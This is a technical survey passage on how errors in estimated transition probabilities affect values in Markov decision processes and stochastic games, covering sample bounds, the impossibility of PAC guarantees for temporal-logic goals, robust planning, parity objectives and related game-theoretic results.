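A learner who needs only the optimal discounted value can avoid the dependence on k. The earlier bound in terms of w, the largest error in the average of V* over next states, uses the optimal values of only one model. If that model is the true process, V* is unknown but fixed before the data arrive, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to its average. With 100 states, two actions and 100 possible next states for each state-action pair, this gives the same bound on the optimal value from about a ninth as many observations.

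Relative accuracy takes more data than L1 accuracy. The standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of observations. With two equally likely next states, 100 observations give a standard L1 error of 0.1. Estimating a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 observations, because the learner has to see the transition about 100 times. In general, estimating a small probability η with a relative error of ρ takes about 1/(ηρ²) observations, which is 1/η times as many as an L1 error of ρ requires with two equally likely next states.

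For a guarantee with failure probability δ, a Chernoff bound, which takes account of how rare the transition is, gives

n ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/(ηρ²).

This is about 1.1 million for η = 0.001, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality would require 184 million, because it allows for as much variation in a rare transition as in a coin toss.

### Two ways to get the support wrong

A transition of probability p fails to appear in n observations with probability (1 − p)^n. To see a transition of probability 0.001 at least once with 95% confidence, a learner needs

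n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999),

or 2,995 observations. If each of 200 state-action pairs has one such transition, seeing all of them with the same confidence takes about 8,300 observations of each pair. Even then, a transition ten times rarer would probably still be missing from any given pair's data only about 44% of the time, so the learner could not be confident of having seen it.

A model built from observed frequencies can omit a real transition but cannot include one that doesn't exist. Omitting a rare transition changes discounted values only slightly unless γ is close to 1, but it can make the long-run value completely wrong. That value may be too high if the omitted transition leads out of a good state that is absorbing in the model, or too low if the transition is the only way to reach a good state.

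Analysts often avoid zero estimates by smoothing, or adding a small number to every count. This can give the model transitions that the real process does not have. Suppose a process has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and never leaves the state it starts in. A learner observes each state n times and adds 1 to every count. In the smoothed model, the process moves from either state to the other with probability 1/(n + 2), so in the long run it spends half its time in each. The table shows the resulting error in the value of the good state.

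| Observations of each state | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.999 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

When smoothing gives positive probability to impossible transitions, more data corrects the discounted values but never the long-run average. Omitting a real transition is a less persistent error, because anyone who keeps sampling its state and action will eventually see it, but nobody knows when every real transition has appeared. For long-run goals, an analyst should therefore smooth only over next states that are known to be possible.

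### Why no fixed number of observations is enough

A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of optimal after a number of observations known in advance. Usually this number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

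Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) show in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such guarantees do not exist for most goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing endless runs with terms such as "always" and "eventually". In their example, a process starts in state g and the goal is to reach state h. One action leads to h with probability p, and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the process stays in g. A second MDP swaps the effects of the two actions.

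Until the learner sees the process leave g, the data are the same in both MDPs. Any policy's chances of success in the two MDPs add up to 1, so no policy can be nearly optimal in both. The learner can only guess, and for one of the MDPs the guess is wrong at least half the time. The number of observations N must therefore satisfy

N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. No fixed sample size N is enough for every p. This holds even if the learner can sample any state and action, so better exploration cannot help.

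Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL goal that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Goals that can be, such as "stay upright for the next 100 steps", remain learnable. Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the example above, and found that the number of observations needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

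The problem remains even if the learner knows the support. Suppose the learner knows that both actions can lead to h and to the dead end, but when the process leaves g, one almost always leads to h and the other to the dead end. The learner still has to see the process leave g to tell which is which, and that can take arbitrarily long.

In concurrent work, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for safety, the goal of never entering a bad state. They compare two MDPs in which the learner can stay in the current state or move to another that also seems safe. In each MDP, one of the two states has a tiny chance of leading to a bad state at every step, and a policy that is nearly optimal in one MDP almost certainly fails in the other. Their result also rules out PAC algorithms for long-run average rewards,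 and they note that the proof can be adapted to the goal of reaching a target.

Alur and colleagues describe methods that correctly replace the long-run goal with a discounted reward if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as in the earlier choice between waiting and trying a rare exit. They also prove that no translation from safety to discounted rewards can avoid this dependence if it simulates at most one step of the original process at a time and turns every sufficiently good policy for the new problem into a good one for the original.

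### Assumptions that restore guarantees

If a lower limit η on the positive transition probabilities is known, a fixed number of observations can guarantee, with high probability, a small error in value at every discount factor γ. Suppose an MDP has ten states, two actions and at most five possible next states for each state-action pair, and η is 0.01. By the Chernoff bound, about 25 million observations of each pair are enough to estimate all the transition probabilities to within 1% of their true values with 95% confidence. The estimated support is then also correct, and the odds bound limits the error in any stationary policy's value to about 0.05 at every γ. Without η, the learner can use Lobel and Parr's bound, but the number of observations needed then depends on γ.

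| Guarantee that values are within 0.05 | Observations of each pair |
|---|---|
| L1 error, γ = 0.9 | 140,000 |
| L1 error, γ = 0.99 | 17 million |
| L1 error, γ = 0.999 | 1.7 billion |
| Relative error with η = 0.01, every γ and the long-run average | 25 million |

These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. A learner can often stop sooner by checking the data during a run.

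Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) do this for Markov chains in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*. Statistical model checking estimates the probability that a system meets a goal by simulating it. When the goal has no time limit, it is hard to know when to stop a run that has not reached its target. In their example, a chain reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise seems to stay in two other states for ever. If one of these states had an unseen transition to the target, however rare, the probability would rise to 1.

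Suppose a simulated run keeps moving between two states, and every possible transition has probability at least 0.01. After 500 visits to a state, the chance of having missed an exit from it is below 1%, so the simulator can treat the two states as a closed class and stop the run. A run may pass through several sets of states that look closed before it reaches one that is, so Daca and colleagues raise the required number of visits with each new candidate. They consider it realistic for many systems to assume a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. Chemists usually know limits on reaction rates, for instance, and an engineer can often read the smallest probability from a program's text without listing its states.

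*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) extended this approach to MDPs. Its algorithm computes lower and upper limits on the best probability of reaching a target, and can report both whenever the user stops it. It gives each observed transition the lowest probability consistent with the data, then counts the unassigned probability as failure for the lower limit and as success for the upper one.

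For example, suppose an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 1/2 each, but in five trials it reaches the target once and the dead end four times. At the paper's confidence level, the margin of error is 0.48. The dead end then has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so success has probability at most 0.68. After 500 trials, the upper and lower limits on the probability of success are about 0.1 apart. An earlier method, which also had to know the number of states, would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

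Ashok and colleagues also tested a learner that knows how many next states each action can lead to. Once all of them have appeared in the data, the learner can be sure that it has missed no possible transition. With this knowledge, the limits on the optimal value were less than 0.01 apart after 30 minutes on each of eleven standard MDPs. With only a lower limit on the probabilities, they were more than 0.1 apart in six cases, and in two of these the algorithm had learned nothing about the value. Knowing the support therefore helps greatly in practice, although it cannot tell us in advance how many observations will be enough.

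*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes instead that the learner knows a time scale for the process, called the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, this is the smallest number of steps in which a run visits every state of some closed class at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such time over all deterministic stationary policies. The paper's algorithm estimates each transition probability to within ε/(|S|T) and finds a policy within 6ε of optimal.

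This works even if the estimated model omits some real transitions. An omitted transition has probability at most ε/(|S|T), so it is unlikely to occur within T steps. If the process could settle in a closed class only after such a transition, T would have to be much larger. The assumption therefore rules out the rare exits that make long-run values jump.

The algorithm treats unfamiliar actions as if they led to success, which makes it more likely to try them. Perez and colleagues prove that the number of steps at which its policy is more than 9ε worse than optimal is at most of order |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. In one lemma, they state an error bound for all next states at once but prove it for only one. Dividing the failure probability by the number of next states fixes this and loosens the bound only slightly.

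The number of observations required by the theory is still large. In one test by Perez and colleagues, a robot has to visit two cells of a small grid repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The combined model of the grid and the goal has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19 for ε = 0.05. The formula requires about 71 million observations of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of optimal. Perez and colleagues never saw a run that ended with a suboptimal policy, and they suspect that far fewer observations would be enough.

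They also give an upper limit on T for learners who know only η, the smallest positive transition probability. This limit grows like η^(−|S|). In the grid, where η is 0.2, it is about 20 billion steps instead of 19 steps. A learner who knows η but not T is therefore better off using the relative-error bound or checking for closed classes during the run.

### Sample bounds that do not grow with the horizon

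Relative errors are also useful when the number of steps H is finite but very large. With H observations of each state-action pair, a typical error in a transition probability is about 1/√H. If the total reward is at most 1, the usual bound on the resulting error in the value is H times this, or about √H, which is uninformative because the value cannot exceed 1.

*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) avoids this by comparing the probabilities of whole runs. Suppose an action leads to two next states with probability 1/2 each, but the learner estimates 0.505 and 0.495. In a run of 10,000 steps that takes each transition 5,000 times, the error in the first probability alone would multiply the run's probability by 1.01^5000, or about 4 × 10²¹. The error in the second almost cancels this, so together they multiply the run's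 probability by (1.01 × 0.99)^5000, or about 0.61.

The cancellation occurs because the two estimates must add up to 1. It fails for runs that take one transition far more often than expected, but these are rare enough to ignore. Li and colleagues also ignore transitions with probability below about 1/H, which are unlikely to occur within H steps. The estimated and true probabilities of each remaining run differ by a bounded factor. Kearns and Singh also treated rare transitions separately, but their bound on the other transitions did not account for this cancellation.

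If the learner can sample any state and action, Li and colleagues need a number of batches of order

|S|⁶|A|⁴ log(1/δ)/ε³,

where each batch contains H observations. The number of batches does not depend on H, although the total number of observations does. If the learner has to reach each state by acting, the number of H-step episodes is (|S||A|)^O(|S|) × log(1/δ)/ε⁵, which is exponential in the number of states. This is because the learner explores by trying every deterministic stationary policy. There are only |A|^|S| of these, however long the horizon, but each may visit an important state much less often than a policy that changes over time.

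The bound is large for most problems. With ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the factor |S|⁶|A|⁴/ε³ is already 16 billion. An earlier bound that Li and colleagues cite is of order |S||A|/ε² + |S|²|A|/ε episodes, or about 4,000 here, times a power of the logarithm of H. Their result shows that dependence on the horizon can be avoided in principle, but they did not try to reduce the other factors.

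*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2022) replaced the exponential dependence on the number of states with a polynomial one, in a bound that still does not depend on the horizon. The algorithm keeps a list of known transitions and uses it to build a reference model. For each state-action pair, it rescales the frequencies of the listed transitions so that they add up to 1, or sends the pair to an extra state if none are listed. Leaving out the unlisted transitions allows the remaining probabilities to be compared by their ratios.

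### Planning for the worst model in a set

A learner can also account for estimation errors when choosing a policy. A robust MDP has a set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and the learner chooses the policy with the highest value under the worst choice from these sets. If the sets contain the true distributions, the policy's value in the real process is at least its worst-case value.

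In an interval MDP, each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper limit. For discounted values, the planner can still solve the Bellman equation by repeated substitution, with an extra step to find the worst distribution for each action. The planner sets every probability to its lower limit, then gives the remaining probability to the next states in order of increasing value, filling each to its upper limit. Suppose that in the three-state example the probabilities of moving from s to G and to B each lie between 0.001 and 0.003. The worst case is 0.001 for G and 0.003 for B, so the chance of reaching G is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both are 0.002.

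All models in an interval MDP share a support if the lower limit is positive for every transition that can occur. But intervals estimated from data often start at zero, so the set contains models with different supports. Suppose a good state with reward 1 has shown no exit in 3,000 observations, and the planner allows a transition to an absorbing bad state with probability between 0 and 0.001. The worst case is the earlier example of a leak from a good state to a bad one, so the good state's worst-case long-run value is 0. Narrowing the interval does not change this unless the upper limit becomes zero. The guarantee is correct but useless, as the impossibility results would suggest. The planner can justify leaving the exit out if it knows that the exit cannot exist, or that its probability would be at least 0.01 if it did, since 3,000 observations would then almost certainly have shown it.

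For discounted values, allowing other supports need not make robust planning very pessimistic. Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, consider all next-state distributions within a Wasserstein distance W of an estimate. Such a set contains models with other supports for any positive W, because moving a tiny amount of probability to a new state costs very little. Let r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, which may depend on the next state, and K that of the true transition law. If the true law lies in the set and γK is below 1, the true optimal value exceeds the robust value by at most

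2rW(1 + γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

This is the sum of their series, in unnormalised units. The factor of 2 is there because the true law and the worst law may lie on opposite sides of the estimate, and it disappears if the estimate is exact. The robust policy's value in the true process is at least the robust value, so the bound also limits the loss from following that policy.

Neufeld and Sester illustrate the bound with a gambler who repeatedly tosses ten coins and bets on whether the next number of heads will be higher or lower than the last. The next toss does not depend on the current one, so K is 0. With r = 1, γ = 0.45 and an exact estimate, robust planning lowers the value by at most 2.64W.

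Multiplying the bound by 1 − γ gives its normalised form, which stays finite as γ tends to 1 if K is below 1. When K is below 1, processes that start in different states but take the same actions become more alike at every step, so the effect of the starting state fades. In Solan's example, where the process never leaves its starting state, K is 1 and the normalised bound grows without limit.

### Learning a simulator for the policies that will use it

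A learner usually fits a model to predict the next state well on average, so a planner may choose a policy that depends on one of the model's rare errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest error in any relevant policy's value. If this error is B, the planner loses at most 2B, by the factor-two argument.

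They reject the weaker aim of matching only the optimal value, because two MDPs can have the same optimal value but completely different good policies, so a plan made for one may fail in the other. But matching every detail can be wasteful. For example, a simulator can ignore random static on a background television without affecting any policy's value, even though it then predicts the whole scene poorly.

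Dann and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and the other looks for a policy whose value the simulator predicts incorrectly. Finding such a policy is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's estimated one-step error as the reward. This fits the earlier identity for discounted values, in which the total error is a sum of local errors weighted by visits. The learner then collects more data in the states this policy visits. On continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered for planning. Policies trained only in the simulator performed nearly optimally in the real environment.

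One of their guarantees uses a score equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to the next state that occurred. The score is infinite if that probability was zero, but giving a tiny probability to an impossible transition barely raises it. A learner who minimises the score therefore has good reason to include transitions that may not exist. Such transitions do little harm to discounted values, the only values the guarantee covers, but they can make long-run values completely wrong, as smoothing does.

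## Do the bounds survive other goals and an opponent?

Chatterjee's bound, (1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1, also covers goals that depend on which states a process visits infinitely often, and games in which an opponent influences the transitions. In all these cases, the optimal values stay close when the ratio distance d_R is small. It is harder to say whether a strategy that works well in one game also works well in similar games.

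### Goals about endless runs

A parity objective gives each state a whole-number priority. A run succeeds if the smallest priority it visits infinitely often is even. For example, if the goal is to visit state t infinitely often, t has priority 0 and every other state has priority 1. Three priorities can express the goal "if requests keep arriving, keep answering them". States where the system answers a request have priority 0, states where a request arrives have priority 1, and all others have priority 2. If the answers stop but the requests continue, the smallest recurring priority is 1 and the run fails.

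*Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* notes that parity objectives can express every goal in linear temporal logic. The states may need added memory to track progress towards the goal. This memory increases |S| in the bound but does not change the ratio distance.

For MDPs with a parity objective, the earlier bounds for reaching a target still apply. Under a fixed stationary policy, the process enters a closed class and visits all its states infinitely often, so the run succeeds if the smallest priority in that class is even. The policy's value is therefore the probability of reaching such a class. Structurally equivalent models have the same closed classes, so the bounds hold for the value of each stationary policy. They extend to optimal values because MDPs always have an optimal deterministic stationary policy for a parity objective.

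This argument fails in games where good strategies need memory. Chatterjee instead uses a 2003 result by Luca de Alfaro, Thomas Henzinger and Rupak Majumdar, which expresses the value of a parity objective as a limit of discounted values. For these discounted values, states with even priority have reward 1 and states with odd priority have reward 0.

A single discount factor is not enough. Suppose a process alternates between s, with priority 1, and t, with priority 0. It visits t infinitely often, so the parity objective has value 1, but the discounted value tends to 1/2, the share of time spent in t. The solution is to give each state s its own discount factor γ(s). Gimbert and Zielonka (2010), in *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, define the payoff of a run s₀, s₁, s₂, … as

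(1 − γ(s₀)) r(s₀) + γ(s₀)(1 − γ(s₁)) r(s₁) + γ(s₀)γ(s₁)(1 − γ(s₂)) r(s₂) + …

This is the expected reward of the state where the process stops, if it stops with probability 1 − γ(s) on each visit to s.

Let the alternating process start in s, and let its stopping probabilities be α in s and β in t. It then stops in t with probability

(1 − α)β / (α + β − αβ).

If α tends to 0 first, this tends to 1 and stays there as β tends to 0. If β tends to 0 first, the result is 0. To get the parity value, we therefore have to take the limits one priority at a time, letting the discount factors of the states with the highest priority number tend to 1 first and those with the lowest last. The process then almost always stops in a state with the smallest recurring priority, and the reward there is 1 if that priority is even.

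Separate discount factors change only the coefficients of the polynomials in the proof of Chatterjee's bound. These coefficients are still nonnegative and the same in both models, so the bound is the same for every combination of discount factors and therefore also holds for all these limits.

### Adding an opponent

In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players choose actions, and the current state and both actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Player 1 wants to maximise the payoff and player 2 wants to minimise it. The value is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, whatever player 2 does. A planner who prepares for the worst model in a set is playing such a game against an opponent who chooses the transition probabilities.

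A game is turn-based if at most one player has a choice in each state. In a concurrent game, both players may choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, so they may need to randomise. Two games are structurally equivalent if they have the same support for every state and pair of actions.

Chatterjee proves that the bound for MDPs holds unchanged for concurrent games with parity objectives. The proof starts with fixed discount factors, for which each player has an optimal stationary strategy, possibly a randomised one. Let σ be such a strategy for player 1 in the game with the higher value. Once player 1 commits to σ, only player 2 has any choices left, so each game becomes an MDP. If player 2 chooses action b in state s, the probability of moving to u is

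Σ σ(a | s) p(u | s, a, b),

with the sum running over player 1's actions a. The weights σ(a | s) are the same in both games, so these averages differ by a factor of at most 1 + d_R. The two MDPs are therefore structurally equivalent and their ratio distance is at most d_R. By the bound for MDPs, σ guarantees almost as much in the game with the lower value as in the other one, so the two values are close. The last step is to let the discount factors tend to 1. Only the values have to converge, so it doesn't matter if the strategies have no useful limit.

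The sharper bound from the odds also holds for games. For every pair of stationary strategies, the odds V/(1 − V) change by a factor of at most (1 + d_R)^(2|S|), so the odds of the game's value also change by at most that factor.

An analyst who starts from an absolute error should convert it to a ratio before fixing any strategies. If a player chooses some actions with tiny probabilities, the resulting MDP can have positive transition probabilities far smaller than the game's η. This does not increase the ratio distance, but dividing an absolute error by the smaller η would give a useless bound.

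### Strategies that need memory

Turn-based games with parity objectives always have deterministic stationary optimal strategies, so Chatterjee's error threshold for MDP policies also applies to these games unchanged. Gimbert and Zielonka asked in 2010 whether optimal strategies for these games are robust to small errors in the transition probabilities. Chatterjee's result shows that deterministic stationary optimal strategies remain nearly optimal if the errors are below the threshold and don't change the support.

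Concurrent games may have no optimal strategy. In a well-known example, player 1 is hiding and wants to run home, while player 2 has a single snowball. If player 1 runs as player 2 throws, player 1 loses. If player 2 throws while player 1 is hiding, or waits while player 1 runs, player 1 gets home. Running with probability 0.01 at each step succeeds with probability at least 0.99, and smaller running probabilities bring the chance of success as close to 1 as desired, so the value is 1. But no strategy guarantees success with probability 1, because player 2 can keep waiting if player 1 never runs, and can otherwise throw at a step when player 1 might run.

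Nearly optimal strategies may also need unlimited memory. The standard example for long-run average payoffs is the Big Match, in which player 1 chooses in each round whether to stop or continue.

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| Player 1 continues | 0 this round | 1 this round |

The value is 1/2 at every discount factor and for the long-run average. With discounting, player 1 can guarantee this by stopping with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in each round. But for the long-run average, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 stops with any fixed positive probability, player 2 can always play right, and the payoff eventually becomes 0 and stays there. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can always play left. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee almost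 1/2 by adjusting the probability of stopping to how often player 2 has played left and right.

Chatterjee's proof relies on player 2 facing a finite MDP once player 1 commits to a stationary strategy. If player 1's strategy instead depends on the whole history, the state has to include that history, so |S| becomes infinite and the proof cannot show that the strategy stays nearly optimal when the transition probabilities change.

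### Neyman's question

Neyman ends *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* with an open question about a sequence of games whose transition probabilities converge to those of an original game without adding new transitions. By Solan's theorem, the long-run values of these games converge to the original game's value. So for any ε > 0, each player in every game far enough along the sequence has a strategy that guarantees an average payoff within ε of the original game's value, or better, over every sufficiently long horizon. But the strategies and the minimum horizon may depend on the game. Neyman asks whether the same strategies and minimum horizon can work for all games far enough along the sequence.

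The question matters to a player who knows the transition probabilities only approximately. Solan's theorem implies that this player's estimated value is nearly right, but the strategy that achieves it may depend on details of the true game that the player doesn't know.

In an MDP, a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal for the long-run average in the original model is nearly optimal in every structurally equivalent model that is close enough. These models have the same closed classes, so the policy's running averages settle at a similar speed in all of them, and one minimum horizon is enough. The same reasoning works for turn-based games with long-run average payoffs, where both players have stationary optimal strategies.

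Neyman proves a similar result for errors in time preferences. In every finite zero-sum game, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently similar ways of weighting payoffs over time, as long as later payoffs never get more weight than earlier ones. A positive answer to the open question would give strategies that tolerate small errors in both time preferences and transition probabilities.

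### How fast the value changes

The bounds limit the change in a game's value under any perturbation of a given size. If the direction of the perturbation is known, the value's rate of change gives a more precise estimate for small perturbations. *Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game* (Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) derives formulas for this rate, called the marginal value. Harlan Mills introduced it in 1956 for matrix games, which last one round and have a table of payoffs. If the table changes from A to A + εB, the value initially changes at a rate equal to the value of the game B when both players may use only strategies that are optimal in A.

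For a discounted stochastic game, the payoff of each pair of deterministic stationary strategies is a ratio of two determinants, N/D. The stochastic game's value is the only number z for which the matrix game with entries N − zD has value 0. Attia and colleagues differentiate this condition to obtain the marginal value, again with both players restricted to optimal strategies. For long-run averages, they find a polynomial equation that relates the value to ε and differentiate that. This requires the value to be continuous at ε = 0, which holds if the perturbation adds no new transitions between different states.

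They apply the method to the Big Match. Suppose that an attempt to stop fails with probability f_L if player 2 plays left and f_R if player 2 plays right, and that the game continues after a failure. For small failure probabilities, the long-run value is about

1/2 + (f_R − f_L)/8.

If f_L is 0.1 and f_R is 0, this predicts a fall of 0.0125. The exact fall, from the polynomial equation, is 0.0132. The odds bound, applied to the only changed transition between different states, allows a fall of up to 0.026.

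In this example, a failed attempt leaves the game in the same state, which was impossible before. The supports therefore differ, but the value doesn't jump. Attia and colleagues point out that Solan's bound depends only on transitions between different states, because the cycle-free graphs contain no others. The bound therefore still applies when a state can repeat in one model but not in the other, as long as the same other states can follow it in both.

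The marginal values of discounted games need not converge to that of the long-run game as γ approaches 1. Suppose a single decision-maker can either wait and earn 0.5 per step, or spend one step without reward to move to the good state G with probability 0.5 + ε and to the bad state B otherwise. The optimal long-run value is 0.5 + ε, so its marginal value is 1. At γ = 0.99, the gamble is worth 0.99 × (0.5 + ε), which is less than 0.5 until ε exceeds about 0.005. The optimal discounted value stays at 0.5 until then, so its marginal value at ε = 0 is 0, as it is for every γ below 1. Attia and colleagues give a similar example in which a reward changes instead of a transition probability.

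Discounted values can also approach the long-run value much more slowly in games than in MDPs. Attia and colleagues cite a game by Elon Kohlberg with a discounted value of 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9999, this is still about 0.01 below its limit of 1. In an MDP, the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ rather than its square root. Chatterjee's bound applies to both games and MDPs because it does not depend on how quickly the values converge.

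### Players who dislike risk

Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, use the bound to justify rounding. In their games, player 1 collects nonnegative rewards with total X and wants to maximise the entropic risk,

−(1/κ) log₂ E[2^(−κX)],

where κ > 0 measures the player's aversion to risk. (The base can be any number above 1.) This measure gives bad outcomes extra weight. In one of their examples, a risky action leads to a total reward of 2 or infinity with probability 1/2 each, and a safe action leads to 6 for certain. The risky action has an infinite expected reward, but with κ = 1 its entropic risk is only 3, so the player prefers the safe action, which has an entropic risk of 6.

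Baier and colleagues turn this into the problem of reaching a target. Whenever the process collects a reward r, it continues with probability 2^(−κr) and otherwise ends. E[2^(−κX)] is then the probability that the process survives until no rewards remain, and player 1 wants to minimize it. Survival probabilities such as 2^(−1/2) are irrational, so a computer usually has to round them.

If the rounded game has the same support, Chatterjee's proof limits the change in the overall survival probability to a factor of (1 + d_R)^(2|S|). Taking the logarithm turns this into a bound on the error in the entropic risk:

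2|S| log₂(1 + d_R)/κ.

With ten states and κ = 1, keeping the error to at most 0.01 requires each rounded probability to be within about 0.035% of its original value. A bound on the absolute error would be much less useful, because small probabilities can correspond to large rewards. For example, a guaranteed total reward of 30 corresponds to a survival probability of about one in a billion, and an absolute error of one in a million in that probability could change the entropic risk from 30 to about 20.
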